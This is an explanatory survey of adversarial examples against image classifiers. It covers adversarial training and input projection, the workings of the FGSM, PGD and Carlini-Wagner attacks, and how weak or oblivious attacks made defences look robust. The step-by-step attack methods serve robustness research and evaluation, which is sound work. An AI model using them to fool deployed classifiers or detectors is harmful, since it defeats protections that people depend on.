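# Adversarial training and input projection as defences against adversarial examples, and why weak attacks overstated them

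## What is an adversarial example, and what do the two defences do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and altered the pixels by amounts that are hard to see. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich.

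Adversarial training and input projection are two of the oldest defences against adversarial examples. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while training it and add the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. In input projection, developers map each image to fewer dimensions, or to the nearest natural-looking image, before the model classifies it, hoping to remove the attacker's change.

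Early tests of both defences were encouraging, but so were early tests of most other defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that most papers proposing a defence had tested it incorrectly or incompletely, and that other researchers soon showed this. How researchers tested the two defences therefore matters as much as how the defences work.

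### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, $x$, and outputs one score per class. These scores are called logits and written $Z(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The model's label, $C(x)$, is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Nearly all the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and aeroplanes. ImageNet is far larger and holds full-sized photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 categories. MNIST is easy (an ordinary network gets 99.4% right) and not very representative. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found defences that helped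 a little on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and they warned against testing on MNIST alone.

Training measures error with a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $y$. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that shows which way to nudge each parameter so that the loss falls. Training repeats these nudges many times. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which has one slope per pixel value and shows which way to nudge each value so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

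Changing one pixel slightly has little effect, but hundreds or thousands of small changes add up when each pushes the classifier towards a mistake. Random changes mostly cancel out. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments, where pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, the classifier still got 51% of digits right after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable to a person. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

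### The perturbation budget

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$. A change $\delta$ produces an adversarial example if

$$C(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label $t$, so that $C(x+\delta) = t$.

The subscript $p$ denotes the norm used to measure the size of the change. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses the customary budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and a budget of 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet.

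A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), each with 256 possible levels. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number by up to eight levels. (Some papers write this as $\varepsilon = 8$.) The L2 budget of 0.5 applies to all the changes together, so the attacker can move every number by a little over two levels or a single number by 127.

People chose the usual budget of eight levels so that the true label stays the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for a budget one-eighth that size. Digital images usually store 8 bits per value and discard anything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that precision. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move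 every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. They used 0.3 on MNIST, where the images are nearly black and white. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its budget and norm.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors catch nearly all the images that the leaderboard's standard attack produces with it. But the standard attack is not designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they studied with attacks designed to do so. A more basic objection is that real attackers do not work within a norm. Carlini and colleagues concede this in their 2019 guide, but they defend the convention by arguing that a model that fails against small, bounded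 changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

There is also a second way to pose the attacker's problem, and it was the original one. Szegedy and colleagues set no budget and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $l$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = l, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^m .$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values. Experiments of this kind report an average distance, while experiments with a fixed budget report an accuracy. A defence can therefore "fail", in that every attack succeeds, and still force the attacker to make somewhat larger changes.

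### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The budget settles the second of these. For knowledge, most later work follows three definitions from Carlini and Wagner, who wrote them for detectors, though they carry over to other defences:

- An oblivious attacker (their "zero-knowledge adversary") builds adversarial examples against the undefended model and does not know that a defence is in place.
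- A black-box attacker ("limited-knowledge") knows which defence is in place and how its developers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
- A white-box attacker ("perfect-knowledge") knows the defence and all its parameters, and can attack the whole system at once.

Black-box attacks are possible because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example built on one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into halves and trained three small networks, two with different shapes on one half and a third on the other half. Transfer was real but rather weak for the smallest changes. Examples built on one of the first two networks gave an error rate of 26.2% on the other network trained on the same half, and 5.9% on the third network. Random noise of about the same size gave 2.6% and 2.4%. When they scaled the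 adversarial changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while equally large noise still gave less than 3%.

A black-box attacker can improve on this by training a substitute model and attacking the substitute. Carlini and Wagner train theirs in the same way as the target, on separate data of similar size and quality. An attacker who can query the target may instead train the substitute to copy the target's outputs. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, the transfer rate then rises as the copy improves, so the attacker can succeed through effort instead of relying on luck.

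Mądry and colleagues tested how an attacker's knowledge affects the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which labels 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. They built adversarial examples on three different networks, using the same seven-step attack and a budget of 8/255 each time. Examples built on an undefended copy of the network, as an oblivious attacker would build them, left accuracy at 86.0%, which on its own would suggest that the network was almost immune. Examples built on an independently trained copy with the same defence lowered accuracy to 64.2%, and examples built on the network itself lowered it to 50.0%. A longer white-box attack, of 20 steps, lowered it to 45.8%.

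Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but it should not rely on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker as a threat in its own right. Carlini and Wagner had included that attacker only to show that some defences fail even against it. They later regretted not making this explicit, and asked others to stop citing them to justify testing against such an attacker.

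Some papers use "black-box" more loosely. In *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2016), the black-box attacker trains an auxiliary model with a typical architecture on similar data, with no mention of copying the defence. That attacker may well be oblivious in the terms above, so a claim of "black-box robustness" needs checking for what the attacker knew.

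### Upper bounds and certificates

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers use attacks, which search for a change that makes the model mislabel an image. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have missed a harmful change. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

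Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. Let $R(\theta)$ be the model's average loss under the worst change within the budget, and $\hat{R}(\theta, f)$ its average loss under the changes that a particular attack $f$ finds. The model's obscurity to that attack is

$$R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, f).$$

A defence can score well because few adversarial examples remain, or because many remain and the attack misses them. The score alone does not distinguish these cases, and no one can compute $R(\theta)$ directly.

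A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can make the model misclassify an image. For each wrong class, a verifier computes an upper bound on how far that class's logit could exceed the correct class's logit under any allowed change. If the bound is negative for every wrong class, the image is certified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose. The share of certified images is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

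Szegedy and colleagues had already described a crude way to get such a guarantee. Each layer of a network can magnify a change only up to some limit, and multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network. If that product is small enough, no adversarial examples exist within a given distance. But the limits they calculated for AlexNet's eight layers multiply to roughly 790,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

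Modern verifiers do much better on small networks, but the tightest can be slow. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) examined an MNIST network with one hidden layer, trained with certification in mind, at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Accuracy under a strong attack was 90.00%, and the tightest verifier proved 86.15%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. That verifier took about five and a half hours per image, but by trying faster verifiers first, the researchers reached the same 86.15% in 45 minutes. A fast verifier with looser bounds proved only 12.31% for the same network.

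Adversarially trained networks are especially hard to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tested one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within the 1,000-second time limit. A second network, which they trained to be certifiable, had 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% certified accuracy, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the first. The adversarially trained network may still be robust, but without proofs, the evidence about networks like it comes almost entirely from attacks and is only as reliable as those attacks.

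### Where the two defences belong

Wang and colleagues sorted the defences of 2016 into those that augment the training set, chiefly adversarial training, and those that make the model more complex, mostly by combining a data transformation with an ordinary network. They argued that no training set can cover the infinitely many adversarial examples, and that an attacker can treat a transformation plus a network as one new network and attack that. They proposed reducing the input to fewer dimensions in a way that cannot be inverted, to block the gradient's path back to the input. Under their own classification, this is a defence that adds complexity.

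The infinite number of possible adversarial examples doesn't by itself show that training on them will fail. Classifiers learn to recognise trucks from a few thousand pictures, even though infinitely many are possible. Experiments are needed to show whether training on adversarial examples generalises in the same way. The objection to added complexity is stronger, and it also applies to a projection unless the projection really leaves the attacker without a usable gradient.

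*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether language models can break published defences, uses a more recent scheme with three groups. Some defences train the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, some use a separate classifier to detect and reject them, and some "purify" the input to remove the attacker's change. Adversarial training belongs to the first group and projection to the third, though the simplest kind of projection fits loosely because the classifier never receives a cleaned-up picture. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce an image to a few dozen numbers, and the classifier is trained on those numbers. In its narrower sense, purification means projection by a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like and replaces the input with a similar,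 natural-looking image.

Adversarial training changes only the values of a model's parameters, so standard attacks run on the trained model without modification. Projection adds a step before the classifier. Uesato and colleagues note that researchers often test such a defence by building adversarial examples on the classifier alone and then feeding them to the defended model. The defended model can look robust to these examples simply because it is vulnerable to different ones. One model in their experiments lost almost no accuracy on transferred examples, although its true accuracy under attack was zero.

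## How do the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks work, and what makes one weaker than another?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack all use the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. FGSM takes a single step. PGD takes many small steps and can restart from a different point. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Researchers still run all three together. For example, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) used them to test a new kind of image classifier.

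### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014. The attacker starts with an image $x$, its correct label $y$ and an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, and then:

1. computes the model's loss on $x$;
2. backpropagates to get the slope of the loss for every pixel value;
3. raises each value by $\varepsilon$ if its slope is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ if its slope is negative.

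As a formula,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker usually also clips the result so that it remains a valid image. Clipping is optional in CleverHans, a library of attacks, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

The formula comes from treating the loss as a straight line near $x$. If $g_i$ is the slope for pixel value $i$, then

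$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Each $\delta_i$ can be anything between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others are. The sum is therefore largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, and the loss then rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A value with a shallow slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because an L-infinity budget limits only the largest change.

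For a linear model with two classes, this is the best possible attack. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the correct class if the total is positive. If every weight is 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the score by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

No other change within the budget lowers the score further. Moving each value up or down at random would typically change the score by only about 0.017. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25.

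FGSM is only approximate even for a linear model if there are more than two classes, because one change usually can't line up with every class's weights at once. In a neural network, the slopes also change as the image changes, and FGSM uses only the slopes at the original image. The evidence on how much they change is mixed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to an adversarial example, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the FGSM direction crosses more such pieces than a random direction does. These results are compatible, since a line made of many short pieces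 can still be nearly straight. Still, the second suggests that the slopes at the original image are a poorer guide in the FGSM direction than in most others.

Carlini and Wagner also measured how often each attack could make undefended networks output a randomly chosen wrong label. They let FGSM try every step size and counted it as successful if any worked. The iterative attack in the table takes many small FGSM steps. The distances are L-infinity distances averaged over successful attacks only.

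| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity version | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

FGSM succeeded on every ImageNet photograph when any wrong label counted as success. Its single step is often enough to make an undefended network misclassify an image, but it rarely produces a specific label.

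Weak attacks also make defences look better than they are. In a later study, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector that caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of unaltered images. FGSM was meant to show that networks behave linearly, and Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only test of a defence.

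### PGD: many steps, with a way back

PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step. Mądry and colleagues write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. (This has nothing to do with input projection, the defence.) The attacker:

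1. picks a random starting point within the budget;
2. takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's signs;
3. projects the result back into the allowed region;
4. repeats the last two steps a fixed number of times;
5. starts again from a new random point, and counts the attack as successful if any run produces a wrong label.

For an L-infinity budget, projection clips each value. If a pixel's original value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, the value must stay between 92 and 108. If the attack starts the pixel at 105 with a step size of 2 and the slope stays positive, the value moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. It stays there unless the slope changes sign. For an L2 budget, projection shortens the whole change to the permitted length.

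The step size and the number of steps limit how far PGD can move each pixel. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Seven steps can move a pixel by 14/255, enough to get from its original value to either edge of the allowed range, but not quite from one edge to the other. Their 20-step test attack could cross the range more than twice. FGSM takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

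The iterative attack in the table above is nearly the same as PGD but starts at the original image, which can determine whether the attack works.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the attacker can change only one number, $d$, to anything between −1 and 1. The original image is at $d = 0$, the loss is

$$\ell(d) = d^3 - 0.1d,$$

and the label flips when the loss exceeds 0.5. (A real cross-entropy loss is never negative, but adding a constant would not affect the slopes.) The label flips only if $d$ is above about 0.84.

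The slope is $3d^2 - 0.1$, which is −0.1 at the starting point. FGSM therefore moves left by the full budget, to $d=-1$, where the loss is −0.9, lower than at the start.

Small steps from 0 also go left, but they stall near $d=-0.18$, where the slope changes sign. The loss there is 0.012, a local maximum, so any small move away lowers it and even a thousand more steps would not help.

A random start often succeeds because the slope is positive everywhere above $d=0.18$, so small steps climb to $d=1$, where the loss is 0.9 and the label has flipped. About 41% of random starts lie in that range. Five starts all fail with probability $0.59^5$, or about 7%, so at least one succeeds about 93% of the time. Guessing five values of $d$ without using the gradient would succeed only about 35% of the time.

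Larger steps can help too. With a step size of 0.5, an attack that starts at −0.3 jumps over the dip in the loss to 0.2 and then climbs to 1. The share of successful starts rises to about 54%. But an attack that starts at exactly 0 now alternates between 0 and −0.5 forever. Someone who tested this model with FGSM alone, or without random starts, would record it as robust on this image.

### How much do steps and restarts matter in practice?

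Mądry and colleagues found that real networks were usually easier to attack than this example. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

On some networks, PGD can need many restarts to find an adversarial example. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested a model trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. They used 1,000 MNIST images and a perturbation budget of 0.3. Under PGD with the usual settings (40 steps of 0.01), the model classified 70.6% of the images correctly. Accuracy fell to 39.0% with 200 steps of about 0.2, and to 5.0% when that attack was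 given 10,000 restarts. Plots of the model's loss showed many local maxima, and for some images very few starting points led to a high one. If one start in 10,000 works, the chance of finding an adversarial example is 0.2% with 20 restarts and 63% with 10,000.

An adversarially trained model's accuracy fell much less under the same three attacks, from 95.2% to 92.7% and then 88.0%. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture holds fairly well for such models, but restarts still lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

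Extra steps and extra restarts are not interchangeable. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 95.6% of images correctly under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered accuracy to 91.8%, while restarting the 40-step attack for 20 runs in all lowered it to 90.4%. Using 20 runs of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered a model's CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. It also reports that an outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found an accuracy of 52.9%. That evaluation used 1,000 test images, so sampling error could account for up to about three points of the difference, but probably not for all of it.

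Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack has finished by doubling the number of steps, which should not raise the success rate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to settle within 100 to 1,000 steps of one level each, though they cite a case that needed a million. This check can't detect an attack stuck at a poor local maximum, like the one at −0.18 above, so they also recommend random starts and report that at least ten have worked well. Recent papers often use fewer. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with five restarts and 10 to 100 steps to supplement AutoAttack.

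### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy and colleagues' problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label, here $t$. A label either flips or doesn't, so the requirement $C(x+\delta)=t$ has no slope to follow. They replaced it with a function $f$ that reaches zero when the label becomes $t$, and minimised a weighted sum:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^m .$$

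The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes towards the target label. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

**The tanh change of variables.** Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner search over a new variable $w$, which can be any number, and compute the image from it:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big).$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the image is always valid. A pixel at 0.5 corresponds to $w=0$, one at 0.88 to $w=1$, and one at 0.9975 to $w=3$. The attacker can then use any standard optimiser. Carlini and Wagner mostly use Adam, whose updates depend on earlier steps, so clipping after each step can disrupt them. In their tests, though, tanh and clipping after each step gave similar results. With the best version of $f$, the average distortion on MNIST was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping. Putting the clipping inside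 the function was worse, at 4.11, because the search can get stuck where the clipped function is flat.

**The logit-difference loss.** The choice of $f$ mattered more. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and settled on

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

This is the highest logit of any other class minus the target's logit. With $\kappa = 0$, it falls to zero when the target's logit reaches the highest of the others, and stays at zero if the target's logit rises further.

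Computing the same gap from probabilities works much worse. On MNIST, with random targets and the tanh variable, the attack found an adversarial example in 44% of cases using probabilities and in all cases using logits. When a network is confident, the target's probability is almost zero and small changes to the image barely affect it. For one objective of this kind, the gradient was about 500,000 times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the original image. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary. Logits change much more evenly, so one value of $c$ can work for the whole search.

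Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows how a poor choice of loss can hide a network's weakness. It trains the network so that its logits become very large, about 80 times larger than usual in Carlini and Wagner's experiment. The probabilities then round to 0 or 1 and the gradients of the usual loss round to zero, so FGSM has no direction to move in. The defence's developers had reported that attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time, although it needed larger changes, and the average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Rescaling the logits should have repaired FGSM, but it still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

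The Carlini-Wagner attack uses a binary search to choose $c$. If the target's logit trails by 2 and the gap shrinks by 4 for each unit of distance the image moves, the attacker minimises $u^2 + c\,(2-4u)$ while the gap is positive, where $u$ is the distance moved. With $c=0.1$ the best distance is 0.2, which leaves a gap of 1.2 and the label unchanged. With $c=0.25$ the best distance is 0.5, exactly enough to close the gap.

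In this linear case a larger $c$ would do no harm. In a real network it makes the first steps move towards the target label with little regard for distance, so the search ends farther from the original input than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of $c$ per attack, with 10,000 Adam steps for each. That took 200,000 gradient computations, compared with one for FGSM and 2,000 for 20 runs of PGD with 100 steps each. Most of the Adam steps were a precaution, since Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000.

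Like PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack can get stuck, so Carlini and Wagner also run it from several random starting points. They draw these from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a later attack of the same type that starts at half that distance.

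The attack also has an untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) adapts it to attack one unusual type of network. The L-infinity version needs a different distance term, because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change. When the optimiser reduces one pixel's change, another becomes the largest, and the search goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

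### Why a distance and an accuracy are hard to compare

FGSM and PGD limit how far an input can be changed, so their results are reported as the model's accuracy within that limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit and should always succeed eventually, so its success rate shows little about the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance between the original and adversarial inputs instead.

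You can't calculate a model's robust accuracy from the average distance to its adversarial examples. Suppose one model's four test images must be changed by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4 to be misclassified, and another model's must all be changed by 1.0. Both averages are 1.0, but at a budget of 0.5, the first model has a robust accuracy of 25% and the second 100%.

The full list of distances is more useful because a researcher can choose any budget and count the images whose distance is larger, which gives the accuracy at every budget from a single set of attacks. With PGD, the researcher must rerun the attack for each budget or search for the smallest successful budget for each image. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark of classifier robustness, takes the second approach and looks for each attack's best setting on every image. This makes the attacks comparable but takes a lot of computation.

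Attacks also have to be compared under the same norm. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74. A Carlini-Wagner example at an L2 distance of 0.33 is much closer to the original image in L2, but it may still exceed the L-infinity limit of 8/255 if it changes a few pixels a lot.

The name "CW" is ambiguous, because some papers use it for PGD with the logit-difference loss. Mądry and colleagues did this when they tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps of this attack, 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, and 56.1% under FGSM, which takes a single step. On this network, taking more than one step mattered much more than the choice of loss.

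### Low-confidence and high-confidence examples

With $\kappa=0$, the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the boundary between two labels. This keeps the change small but leaves no margin, so saving the image can undo the attack. The search treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file rounds them to 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time until the label flips again.

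A defence the attacker ignored can have the same effect on a larger scale. In the linear example above, the label flips at a distance of 0.5. If the defence removes a fifth of the change, the image moves back to 0.4, where the original class leads by 0.4 again and the model classifies the image correctly. The defence looks successful, although a slightly larger change would have fooled the model.

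The parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target's logit must lead before the attack stops. With $\kappa=2$ in the same example, the attack stops at a distance of 1.0. After the defence removes a fifth of the change, the image is at 0.8 and the target still leads by 1.2. Carlini and Wagner call examples made with such a margin high-confidence adversarial examples.

They also transfer better to other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, then used examples built on one to attack the other. The success rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. Reaching 100% against a network with defensive distillation took $\kappa = 40$. Mądry and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Transferred examples made with cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing after the label flips, lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy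 to 64.2%. Those made with the logit-difference loss lowered it only to 78.7%, although the two losses were almost equally strong in direct attacks on the network.

An oblivious test, in which the attacker ignores the defence, can make a weak defence look strong. Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors tested a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it before the image is classified. The blur undid 80% of low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, and high-confidence examples needed three times the distortion to survive it. But averaging neighbouring pixels is equivalent to adding another convolutional layer, with an ordinary gradient. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier together, the average distance to an adversarial example did not increase. Attacking a defence with no usable gradient requires BPDA, which substitutes the gradient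 of a similar smooth function, while attacking one with random steps requires EOT, which averages gradients over the random choices.

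## Why did training on single-step attacks look like a solution?

One-step attacks made adversarial training practical. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of adversarial and unaltered images, but each adversarial image needed a slow optimisation. FGSM, a one-step attack, needs only one extra gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples throughout training. Networks trained this way resisted FGSM well, and some ImageNet networks even labelled FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. Most of that resistance disappeared when researchers attacked with more steps or added random noise before the single step.

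### FGSM training on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta,x,y) = \alpha L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5, which was a first guess, so the losses on the original and adversarial images count equally. For each batch of images, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, builds the FGSM images, and then updates the parameters to lower the combined loss. It uses the updated network to build the next batch's adversarial examples, so the examples change as the network does.

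On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, because random changes mostly cancel out. The error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.782% over five training runs with adversarial training, compared with 1.14% without it. A defence that also improves ordinary accuracy is attractive. However, the network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial examples it got wrong.

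FGSM examples built on the original, undefended network gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples built on the trained network itself. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker who can see the model can use any attack available to one who cannot, and so should do at least as well.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the non-invertible projection described earlier, got a very different result from an adversarially trained MNIST model. Its error rate was 2.1% on clean images, 25.1% on adversarial examples made from the original, undefended model, and 78.1% on examples made from the trained model itself. Training had made the model fairly robust to an oblivious attacker, but a white-box attacker could still fool it on most digits.

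Two adversarially trained MNIST models had white-box error rates of 17.9% and 78.1%. Differences in the networks and the training could explain some of the gap. But a low error rate under FGSM may also mean that FGSM has stopped working properly on the model, and the experiments on ImageNet showed two ways that can happen.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied one-step adversarial training to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial versions. They drew the budget at random for each image, up to 16 out of 255 pixel levels, because networks trained with a fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

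When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly labelled 76.6% of unaltered images and 87.0% of FGSM images with a budget of 16. The attack was making images easier to classify, an effect they call label leaking. A label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example built using the true label but misclassifies one built from the same image without using that label.

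FGSM computes its gradient from the loss for the correct label, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels depends on that label. For example, the step might tend to leave one faint texture on photographs of dogs and another on photographs of cats. A network trained on many such images can learn to identify the label from the texture, even for photographs it would otherwise misclassify. Ordinary images lack this texture, and an attacker has no reason to add it.

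Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished with attacks that do not use the true label. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to recognise. The researchers therefore switched to a single-step attack towards the class the network considers least likely, and advised against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness.

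Label leaking explains little of the earlier MNIST result. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' network, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, while FGSM training had reduced errors by more than 7,000.

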